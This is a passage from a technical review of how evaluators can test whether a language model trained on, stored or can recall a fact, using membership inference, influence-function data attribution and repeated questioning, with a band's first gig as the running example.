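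Sets of documents are much easier to identify than single documents when they are properly matched, because random differences between documents average out. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a false-positive rate of 5%. With the model from before mid-training as the reference, the same test needed 87 pairs. With the twin as the reference, comparing the average scores of 20 members with those of 20 non-members gave an AUC of 0.990.

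A collection test might show that a developer trained on a music site. That would make it more likely that the site's page about the gig was in the corpus, but the crawler could still have missed that page or the filters removed it. The evaluator also needs matching non-members, and for a private corpus the only certain ones are pages written after the model's release, which brings back the problem with dates.

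### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Exact repetition makes a document much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers more than once and measured them against the twin.

| Copies in training | Extra log probability per token | Papers caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The trace grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. The percentages in the last column are less precise because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs, so one or two held-out papers determined the cutoff.

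The number of copies of a text is different from the number of times a fact appears. If thirty websites describe the Oasis gig in their own words, the model has thirty chances to learn the fact, but it was trained on each page only once. A test of any one page would probably fail to detect that the model was trained on it.

The trace of a single exposure also fades as training continues. On average, 68% of the peak remained after another 1,000–2,000 updates to the weights, and 19% after 12,000–16,000. Yet documents from early in the stage ended up about as detectable as later ones. Training changed the weights more at first than towards the end, so early documents left a bigger initial trace and then lost more of it. Banaei and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the 4-trillion-token stage, so it is unknown how much of the trace remains for a page from the start of that stage.

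After the institute's full post-training recipe for turning the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and the test caught 4.7% of the trained-on documents at a 1% false-positive rate. The documents that showed the largest effects changed considerably, since the correlation between effects before and after post-training was only 0.32. So a model that has learned to say "I don't know" still carries traces of its earlier training, but they are no easier to detect.

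All of this comes from one small model and one way of inserting text. A larger model might retain more from a single exposure.

### What a positive or negative result is worth

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 pages, and the model was trained on 500 of them. At the rates above, the test flags 19 of the 500 members (3.8%) and 5 of the 500 non-members (1%). Of the 24 flagged pages, 19 are members, so a positive result raises the probability of membership from 50% to 79%. The other 976 pages include 481 members, so a negative result lowers it to 49%.

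| Probability of membership before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 20% |
| 50% | 79% | 49% |
| 95% | 99% | 95% |

Positive results are useful but rare. A negative result provides almost no evidence either way, so it can't show that a model was right to abstain, even under the exposure standard.

Part of the reason is the strict cutoff, which misses most members to avoid false alarms. A looser cutoff makes a negative result more informative and a positive one less so. If members' and non-members' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.767 could catch about 70% of members while wrongly flagging 30% of non-members. A negative result would then lower the probability from 50% to 30%, and a positive one would raise it only to 70%. This calculation still assumes the twin as a reference. The best score without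 a reference had an AUC of 0.566, and a negative result at the equivalent cutoff would lower the probability only to about 45%.

A negative result is stronger evidence when the text would have been repeated. At eight exact copies, the test catches 79% of members, so a negative result at the strict cutoff lowers the probability that the model trained on eight copies from 50% to about 17%. The model could still have trained on one copy, or on the same fact in other words.

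### When the page is missing but the fact is there

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data, but an evaluator judging an abstention wants to know whether the model should have known a fact. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" even for texts. A text outside the corpus may overlap heavily with text inside it, and a lightly reworded copy of a training text no longer matches the original.

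The table shows what this means for a test of today's version of a page about the gig, assuming the test can detect the page itself.

| What the corpus contains | Was the fact in the corpus? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The page itself | Yes | Positive |
| A copy with a few edits elsewhere | Yes | Positive |
| An older version, before somebody added the sentence about the gig | No | Positive |
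| A page that states the fact in different words | Yes | Negative |

The second and third rows follow from *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), in which Liu, Liu and colleagues chose 200 news articles that had run elsewhere in slightly different versions. They further trained many copies of a model with 2.8 billion weights, randomly including or leaving out each article. From these copies they learned how a model scores an article it has trained on, and how it scores one when it has trained on neither that article nor its near-duplicates. They set the cutoff to give a false-positive rate of 1%.

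The test worked almost perfectly under those conditions. But when a model had trained on near-duplicates of an article and not on the article itself, the test labelled the article a member 99.70% of the time. With passages from Wikipedia and a smaller model, near-duplicates raised the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 81%. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining still left a false-positive rate of more than 90%, against a nominal 5%, because looser matches remained.

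These models had received further training on a small amount of text, where each article leaves a much stronger trace than it would among trillions of tokens, so the 99.70% isn't an estimate for a leading model. It does show that a positive result can come from training on a near-duplicate of the article being tested. Such a result would be a serious error in a copyright dispute over one article, but it may be close to the right answer for an evaluator, since a syndicated copy usually states the same facts. The models' scores indicated very clearly whether they had trained on near-duplicates (AUC 0.98), but not whether those near-duplicates contained the one sentence that matters to the evaluator.

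When Liu and colleagues replaced the near-duplicates with paraphrases that shared almost no phrases with the original, the false-positive rate under the same score fell from 88% to 10%, against a nominal rate of 5%. A model could therefore learn a fact from a paraphrase, and a test of the original page would detect almost nothing.

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, tried to show this directly. They further trained Llama 3.2 3B on either original documents or versions reworded by other language models, then tested for the originals. When training added a small set of new weights and left the old ones unchanged, rewording lowered the average AUC from 0.66–0.69 to 0.56–0.60, depending on the source. When training changed all the weights, the AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. Members and non-members were comparable,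 since a classifier given only the words performed near chance.

Ertan and colleagues also had three language models grade answers to questions about the material. The answers scored an average of 49.5 after light training on the originals and 52.8 after training on the reworded versions, so rewording weakened the membership inference test without lowering the score.

The result is weaker evidence about facts than it looks. The model scored 47.8 before any of this training, and it still scored 49.1 in another version where Ertan and colleagues also removed names, numbers and dates. A measure that hardly changes when those details are removed can't show whether the model learned where a band played its first gig. The drop in AUC is the firmer finding. It matters for any developer that trains on synthetic rewrites of web pages, because testing the original pages may miss much of what the model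 was trained on.

### Testing for a person instead of a page

One response is to test whether a model has seen information about a particular person or organisation, rather than a particular text. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, call this entity-level membership inference. Their method needs only text the model generates, so it would suit closed models.

One method is to give the model a name, a list of related names as clues, and a question such as "Who is this?" The question is asked repeatedly while varying one thing, such as the order or selection of the clues or the randomness of the model's output. A classifier then uses the similarity of the answers to predict whether the model was trained on text about that person or organisation, since a model trained on such text should repeat the same facts more consistently. On OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model whose training corpus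 includes the Wikipedia pages used in the test, the AUC reached 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organisations. On the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, whose corpus is private, it reached 0.94 for people.

The way Zhu and Yang built the non-members casts doubt on those figures. A member is a real person with a Wikipedia page, and all 20 clues come from that page. For a non-member, they join the first half of one real name to the second half of another and draw each clue from a different, randomly chosen page. For example, Noel Gallagher and Marie Curie could become "Noel Curie". Noel Gallagher's clues might include Oasis, Manchester and Creation Records, while Noel Curie's might include a Danish village, a tennis player and a shipping company.

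The clues reveal which names are spliced, even though the splicing was meant to keep the two groups similar. A model that was never trained on text about Gallagher could still infer from his list that he was a musician from Manchester, and give that answer every time. Curie's list doesn't point to anyone in particular, so the answers will vary. Qwen's answers sometimes described the clues as "a random assortment of names and dates".

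Das and colleagues found the same flaw in the older benchmarks, where dates rather than coherent clues gave away the answer. Zhu and Yang compare their method with three existing attacks, but not with a classifier that sees only the clues. They report that accuracy generally improves as they add clues, which they attribute to the clues activating the model's memory. But a longer list also makes it more obvious whether the clues belong together. A fairer test would give the invented people coherent clues too, perhaps from a made-up biography, and check that nobody could separate the groups without the model.

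Even a sound version of the method would have trouble with abstentions. If a model replies "I don't know who this is" to every version of the question, the method treats the near-identical answers as a sign that the model saw the person in its training data. Zhu and Yang noticed a mild form of this problem in Qwen, which repeated remarks about unrelated clues and so gave more similar answers about invented people.

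The test's target is also broader than the evaluator needs, since a model can correctly answer many questions about Oasis without having been trained on text that mentions where they played their first gig. And because the test relies on the model's output about a person, it can't distinguish a model that was trained on the information but failed to store or recall it from one that was never trained on it.

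## Data attribution: tracing an answer or an abstention to training examples

A model can train on a page about the Oasis gig without learning the answer from it, so data attribution tries to estimate how much each page contributed. Attributing the answer to a page means claiming that the model would have been less likely to answer "Oasis" without it. This is a causal claim, whereas OLMoTrace only matches wording.

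### What an influence score estimates

The direct way to check such a claim is to train the model twice, once with the page and once without it. Speck and Shepard (2026) did this on a small scale in *Learned, Then Lost*, training 32 copies of GPT-2, each with 124 million weights. The copies were in groups of four that were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one row in a batch of 256 differed between them. One copy saw a passage about a real person, and another saw a passage about an invented person.

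Fifty steps later, the copies trained on a passage gave each of its tokens about 4% more probability than copies trained on the other passage. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. This is fairly informative for the invented person, because the experiment could have detected an effect smaller than the original one, but it means little for the real person, where the experiment was not that sensitive. A page from so early in training may well have no measurable effect on the finished model.

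Nobody can retrain a large model for every page, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a method from statistics. For a training text *z* and a question with its answer *q*, the score is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the penalty that training reduces. Here it is the negative log probability of the text. The score divided by *n*, the number of texts in the corpus, predicts how much the loss on the answer would rise if *z* were missing. A positive score therefore means that *z* made the answer more likely.

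- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training text. It has one number per weight and describes how training on the text pushes each weight.
- H is the Hessian, which describes how the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the weights change. Where it curves steeply, the rest of the corpus holds the weights in place, and the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the text's push. In flatter directions more of the push survives.
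- ∇L(q) describes how much a change in each weight matters to this particular answer.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the training text and (1, 3) for the answer. Multiplying the gradients weight by weight and adding the results gives a score of 2 + 3 = 5, and the first weight supplies 40% of it. Now suppose the loss curves steeply along the first weight (4) and gently along the second (0.5). Dividing the text's gradient by the curvature changes it to (0.5, 2) and the score to 0.5 + 6 = 6.5, of which the first weight supplies only 8%. The first weight might be one that every English sentence uses, which would make it a poor sign that this text taught the model this answer.

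### Shortcuts and broken assumptions

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to avoid this problem.

| Method | What replaces the Hessian | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing; the method compares the two gradients directly | Common features of text can swamp specific ones |
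| TrackStar | The usual size of each weight's gradient, and the correlations between compressed gradients | Compression loses detail |
| K-FAC | For each layer, a product of two much smaller matrices | It ignores links between layers |

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called TrackStar. It compresses the gradient of each passage to about 65,000 numbers and gives less weight to patterns that all the test questions share, such as the words "is located in the following country". It then scales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages tend to score highest. The compressed gradients for a corpus of 365 million passages filled 87 terabytes, but the method can reuse them for every new question.

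The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop before that point, and real loss surfaces have some directions that are flat and some that curve downwards. The inverse in the formula doesn't exist if any direction is flat, and it reverses the push in directions that curve downwards. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates, so it no longer predicts the effect of removing a text and retraining.

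The effect of removing a single text may also be the wrong thing to estimate. If thirty pages state the Oasis fact, deleting any one might change nothing, although deleting all thirty would remove the answer. Each page would correctly get a score near zero, and an evaluator who read the scores one at a time would conclude that none of the pages mattered. Random differences between training runs can also be larger than the effect of one page.

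### Keyword search against influence scores

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on a model with 8 billion weights and its entire training corpus. For each of 5,415 facts, they checked whether the passages it ranked highest stated the fact. BM25 keyword search put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

TrackStar did better than BM25 on a different measure. Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. It rose by 2.11 percentage points on average with TrackStar's passages and by 0.83 with BM25's. In a smaller test, sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the passages TrackStar retrieved. Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages stating a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's prediction.

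That measure favours TrackStar, though, because the effect of one more training step is, to a first approximation, the similarity between two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The measure also reflects what the model could still learn from a passage, rather than what it learned from it the first time.

The advantage didn't hold up in a later comparison either. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and traced whole sentences from its output back to training passages. One step of training on BM25's top ten passages changed a sentence's likelihood by 57% on average. TrackStar's top ten changed it by 8.9%, and ten random passages by 8.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to TrackStar because it left out TrackStar's correction for patterns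 shared by the questions and counted decreases in likelihood as well as increases.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues suspected that keyword search had been doing best because questions and source passages share so many words. Their benchmark, *DATE-LM* (2025), breaks that overlap. They chose 20 pairs of answers, such as Italy and Canada, and replaced the first with the second in half of the relevant training examples. A model trained on the statement that caciocavallo cheese was created in Canada might also say that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, when he actually died in Italy. The task is to find the altered examples that caused the mistake.

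The table compares both kinds of test by mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the first correct passage. A score of 1 means a correct passage always came first.

| Test | What counts as a correct source | BM25 | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, full corpus | A passage that states the fact | 0.687 | 0.338 (TrackStar) |
| Jiao and colleagues, older fact set | A passage that states the fact | 0.850 | 0.465 (gradient similarity) |
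| Jiao and colleagues, altered answers | An example with the same false substitution | 0.826 | 0.970 (gradient similarity) |

The last two rows use the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a better model can't explain the reversal. The tests differ in what they count as a source. No training example states that Ferrero died in Canada, so a search for his name can't find one, and the gradient method gets credit for finding the examples that taught the model to replace Italy with Canada. The first two rows are the better guide for the Oasis question, where the evaluator wants the pages that state the fact.

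Retraining gives the gradient methods stronger support. When Jiao and colleagues retrained the model without the ten examples per answer that gradient similarity ranked highest, it repeated the false substitutions in only 1% of the test cases, compared with 27% when they removed BM25's choices instead. A gradient method also had more effect than BM25 on the older fact set, even though BM25 had been far better at finding passages that state the fact. But these models had learned from only a few thousand examples in a late stage of training, where ten examples can matter far more than among trillions of tokens.

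The number of candidates also affects the results. In Chang and colleagues' replication, TRAK, an older method related to TrackStar, reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when searching about 300 sentences for the source, and 0.001 when searching 19.6 million.

### What the highest-ranked texts contain

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these studies by model size, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, to trace 40 factual questions for each of two Cohere models. Ranking the full corpus for one question would have taken about as much computation as training the model, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents. A document containing the answer appeared among the 500 most influential for 55% of the questions with the 7-billion-weight model and 30% with the 35-billion-weight one.

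Those percentages probably understate how well the method works. Many answers may have been in documents outside the sample, and an English keyword search could have missed the influential documents in Spanish and Portuguese. Ruis and colleagues also chose questions that each model got wrong half the time. They attribute the larger model's lower figure to its more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

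Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge of a fact depended on the supposed sources. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and found which facts it had learned. Then they deleted the sentences that named both entities in each of those facts, along with many that named only one, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did not learn 261 of those facts. For these, at most 26% of the ten sentences that the attribution methods ranked highest named both entities. On another corpus, with only 52 such facts, the best figure was 35%. The same methods did much better at tracing some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% for one.

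With K-FAC, two-thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model named only one of the two entities. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because scaling every gradient to the same length gives a single name more weight in a short text.

Some of those sentences may be real causes that the test marks as failures, since Nadkarni and colleagues' retraining experiments suggest that documents naming only one entity help a model learn a fact. The list of 261 facts may also include some that never depended on the deleted sentences. The reported accuracies imply that the second model learned about 160 facts the first one hadn't. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the deletions removed competing answers, but the cause could be ordinary variation between training runs, which would move facts in both directions.

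Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, made up facts so that they would know every document that could have taught the model each one. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on these facts, such as an invented function that always returns the same value. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. When they added irrelevant documents that copied the format of the question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name to search for.

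Yu and colleagues trace the failures to two ordinary design choices. Most methods average over a whole document, although only a few tokens state the fact. And the standard loss almost ignores tokens that the model already predicts well. If *p* is the probability the model gives to a token, then

gradient of the standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is −log(p/(1 − p)). If a model gives "Boardwalk" a probability of 99% in a training sentence, the standard loss keeps only 1% of that token's gradient. The better the model knows the sentence, the less the crucial word contributes to its score.

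Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document fixed most of the problem. In one test with distracting documents, the share of correct documents that a simple gradient comparison found rose from 1% to 100%. The new loss also helped on an older set of real facts. When Yu and colleagues deleted the documents TRAK ranked highest and retrained, accuracy fell by 40% with the log-odds loss and by 8% with the standard loss. Some of the poor results in earlier studies may therefore come from the loss they used rather than from influence functions in general.

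### Tracing an abstention

The reply "I don't know" contains no fact to trace, but an evaluator can trace the answer the model didn't give by calculating which training texts affect the probability of "Oasis" after the question. This works because the formula applies to any reply the evaluator supplies. The evaluator can also trace the abstention by calculating which texts affect the probability of "I don't know."

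Tracing an answer and tracing an abstention can lead to quite different training data, because a model may decline a question it could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, models that had chosen "Unknown" got about 66% of the same questions right when that option was removed, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

For the missing answer, attribution might show whether the model leans towards "Oasis" because of pages that state the fact or because of looser associations with Manchester. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers in a similar way. In one, the model gave English as the language of "Présent", and a highly ranked passage repeated that an entry was "only available in English". Most of the top passages for wrong answers matched only part of the fact, which suggests that the model was guessing. But partial matches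 were also common for right answers, so finding them for "Oasis" wouldn't prove that the model never stored the fact.

Post-training examples are the natural place to look for the source of a model's decision to decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model that could consult documents before and after fine-tuning meant to improve abstention. The fine-tuning made the model much more likely to decline, whatever facts it had stored. Correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the fine-tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

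*From Reweighting to Rewriting* traces a model's readiness to abstain to individual training examples, using four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The researchers measured the average log probability of an abstention on 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They then used EK-FAC to estimate each fine-tuning example's effect on that average and ranked the examples accordingly. In one "helpful" example, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply declines because she is fictional. In a "harmful" one, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply compares them anyway.

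They then changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, taken from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the examples in the same order.

| Change to the selected examples | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|
| Delete them | Weak and inconsistent, sometimes the opposite of the prediction |
| Count them twice | Weak and inconsistent, sometimes the opposite of the prediction |
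| Replace the replies with abstentions | A clear increase, larger than from rewriting random examples |
| Replace the replies with answers | A clear decrease, larger than from rewriting random examples |

Influence functions are supposed to predict the effect of deleting an example or counting it twice, so their failure on those tests is a serious problem for the causal claim. An evaluator can't say that the model declined because of the Alice example. The scores did identify examples related to unanswerable questions, where a different reply would teach the model a lot. But rewriting an example only measures what the changed version could teach, so it doesn't show what the model learned from the original.

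The pattern was similar when the researchers traced refusals of harmful requests in the largest model. On one set of harmful prompts, the model's safety score was 0.792. Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals raised it to 0.880, and rewriting them to comply lowered it to 0.334. Deleting the examples or counting them twice left it at about 0.78. Rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score almost as much, to 0.346, so choosing examples by influence wasn't always necessary.

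None of this explains why a model abstained on one particular question about Oasis. The target was an average over hundreds of questions, most of them with no available answer, and the method covered only fine-tuning on written examples. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that the model generates itself. *AbstentionBench* found that one such stage made models worse at abstaining. That stage had no fixed set of written replies to trace the change to.

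### Without the corpus or the weights

Calculating influence scores requires the model's weights, to compute gradients, and the training corpus, to supply candidate examples. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested calculating the scores without the original model's weights, using a substitute model trained on the same data. This worked fairly well when the substitute had the same general architecture as the original, even at a different size, but not when its architecture was chosen at random.

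The substitute still needs the original training data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has all of it, and say that without it the task fails and researchers usually turn to membership inference. *DataDignity* (2026), which traces replies to fabricated articles, also gives each method the full set of candidate documents. Attribution isn't possible for the leading closed models, because an evaluator has neither their weights nor their training data.

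Many other models have open weights but a private corpus. An evaluator could score pages from a stand-in corpus instead, and newer methods might make this computationally practical. Berdoz and colleagues train one copy of the model to make a reply more likely and another to make it less likely, then rank texts by how differently the two copies predict them. This avoids calculating a gradient for every page.

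But the score only estimates how training on a page would affect the answer, so a high score wouldn't show that the model had trained on that page. Every text has a gradient, and the formula doesn't depend on whether the text was in the corpus. A page about the Boardwalk that the developer's filters removed could score as highly as one they kept. A low score isn't evidence that a page was absent either, because the standard loss gives little weight to words the model has already learned to predict. Scoring a stand-in corpus therefore adds almost nothing to a keyword search of it, which at least finds the pages that state the fact.

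If a developer publishes its fine-tuning examples but not its much larger pretraining corpus, an evaluator with the weights could look for the examples that encourage abstention, but not for the page that should have taught the model about Oasis.

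## Questioning the model to see whether the fact is stored

An evaluator without access to the weights or the training text can still question the model. If the model first says it doesn't know but gives the correct answer after more questioning, and a lucky guess is unlikely, then the fact was in the training corpus and the model stored it. Searching a stand-in corpus can't establish this. Another "I don't know" is much weaker evidence that the fact isn't stored, because a different question might have drawn out the answer.

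The available tests differ mainly in how hard they push the model for the answer. Pushing harder finds more stored facts, but it also counts more correct guesses as stored facts.

### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark, which has 2,150 facts with ten questions about each. A language model picked the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, choosing names, dates and numbers that the preceding text narrows down to one right answer without giving it away. It then wrote the questions and used web search to discard any with more than one good answer. Leading models all failed at least one question on 237 of the remaining facts, so the researchers checked those by hand and removed 43.

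Each fact connects two names. A direct question gives the name that the page mentions first and asks for the other, and a reverse question does the opposite. Here is how the ten tasks would look for the Oasis fact if the source were an article about the band.

| Task | Oasis version | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the article, cut off after "played their first gig at the" | Encoding |
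| Question in context | The same text, but ending with "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | Encoding |
| Direct question, in two wordings | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | Recall |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" | Recall |
| Multiple-choice versions of those four | The same questions with four options | Recognition |

Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade for a question *q* is

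g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The definitions of encoding and knowledge use the same "some" and "every" as the two knowledge boundaries described earlier:

- A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four direct and reverse questions.

Calderon and colleagues tested encoding without "thinking" (their word for extended reasoning before the answer) and tested knowledge both with and without it. The combined results fall into five profiles. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models, all of which came from Google or OpenAI.

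| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
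| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

The leading models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Thinking reduced these failures to 11% and 12%. Among the Gemma models, going from one billion weights to 27 billion cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, but recall failures rose because the larger model had stored far more facts that it could fail to recall.

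Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this test, so the exact percentages have probably changed.

A model fails any single question less often than these figures suggest, because a fact counts as known only if the model passes all four. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%.

### Where recall fails

Rare facts are much harder to recall than to store. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-read fifth of pages with facts from the most-read fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

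Reverse questions, such as the Oasis question, can also fail to reveal a stored fact. An article about Oasis names the band long before the club, so a model that learned the fact there has to recall it in the opposite order when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. If the model's answer is "I don't know", the evaluator should then ask where Oasis played their first gig.

Thinking helps most with rare facts and reverse questions. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them. Across the models trained to reason before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

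Reasoning helps even with questions that need no reasoning, possibly because the model works out the answer from related facts, or because it writes down related details that then prompt the stored fact. More varied answers would also make it more likely that one of the eight is right, but Calderon and colleagues rule this out as the main reason for the models trained to reason, because those models' answers became more consistently correct. Gemma 3, which was only instructed to think step by step, mostly did give more varied answers.

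Calderon and colleagues favour the last explanation because thinking helped far more with encoded facts than with others. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, as they partly acknowledge. A model that has stored where Oasis first played has probably stored many other facts about Oasis, so it has more to reason from. An evaluator who gets "Oasis" only after long reasoning should read the reasoning, if the interface shows it, to see whether the model recalled the gig or inferred the answer from other facts.

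### What the encoding test can get wrong

The source text might let a model guess the fact. For example, the opening of an article about Oasis mentions Manchester, and a model that has never seen the fact could complete "played their first gig at the" with the name of a well-known Manchester club. Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out guessable answers, and Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't make the answer obvious to every model. But stronger models guess better. A good control would be to run the same test on pages about events after the model's training data ends, where any correct completion would have to be a guess.

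A model can also fail the encoding test on a fact it has stored. WikiProfile tests each fact with only two prompts, both built from one version of one page, and the model may have learned the fact from a different page. There is some evidence that such failures are uncommon. If they were common, models should regularly pass all four ordinary questions about facts the test had classed as not encoded. When models answered without thinking, that happened for fewer than 0.5% of facts in every model. This check isn't very sensitive, though, because a model that can't easily produce a stored fact in its original context will seldom pass all four questions without any context.

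The source page also has to suit the question. An article about Oasis can't test whether a model will supply "Oasis", because the band's name appears throughout it. WikiProfile therefore has no in-context reverse questions. An evaluator could instead use a page about the Boardwalk, cut off just before it names the band, or use the Oasis article and test whether the model supplies "Boardwalk".

Wikipedia is one of the easiest sources for a test like this, and the opening paragraph of an article usually has its best-known facts. A score of 95–98% is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored obscure facts, such as who the support act was at a minor gig in 1991.

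The biggest problem for judging abstentions is that the formula for g(q) leaves out replies that don't attempt an answer. Suppose a model says "I don't know" seven times and "Oasis" once. Its grade is 1 ÷ (1 + 0), or 100%, so it passes, although it answered only one time in eight. If it abstains all eight times, the question has no grade. Calderon and colleagues then drop the fact if the other question of the same kind has no grade either, which removed 1–4% of facts for most models. This hardly affects their results, since they asked for short answers and few replies were unattempted. But an evaluator studying abstentions needs to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and then find out what the model would have said instead of abstaining.

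### Rewording and repeated sampling

The easiest next step is to reword the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) gave trivia questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, then repeated each one with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. They counted the knowledge as accessible if any version got the right answer. With ten rewordings, this happened for 62% of the questions that the models had failed at first.

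Results for each question had mostly stopped changing by about ten rewordings. Another rewording might still produce a right answer, so Kim and colleagues treat the share of questions the model got wrong in every version as an upper limit on the share of facts it can't access.

In WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues compared a formal and a natural wording of each question in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. This may be compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, because the tests compared overall success rates, which stay the same if a new wording corrects some answers and makes as many others wrong. Kim and colleagues also required only one right answer among many attempts, while WikiProfile requires a majority.

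One right answer is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact. For the typical question that Kim and colleagues counted as accessible, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly, and Llama 13%. A model that answers "Oasis" to 5% of questions about famous bands from Manchester has a 40% chance of saying it at least once in ten independent tries, and a 79% chance in thirty. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings didn't hint at the answer, but that doesn't rule out luck. For the Oasis question, the evaluator could ask which famous band played its first gig at some other Manchester club. If the model says "Oasis" just as often, its right answers about the Boardwalk are probably guesses.

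Asking the question repeatedly in the same wording gives a better estimate of how reliably the model recalls the fact. WikiProfile's eight samples are enough for averages over thousands of facts but too few to judge a single fact. A model that answers correctly 40% of the time will pass about one time in six if passing requires at least five right answers out of eight.

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of allowing the models to abstain. Without that option, the models failed every version of 36% of the questions they had first got wrong, and never expressed doubt on them. When one of the instructions told them to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, and the share of questions on which they expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%. So when no wording produced the right answer, the models were usually able to express doubt. However, a question counted as one on which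 they expressed doubt even if they did so in only one version.

### Multiple choice

A model may recognise an answer it can't produce. In WikiProfile, reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models when the models had to write the answer. When the models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the connection in both directions but had trouble recalling it.

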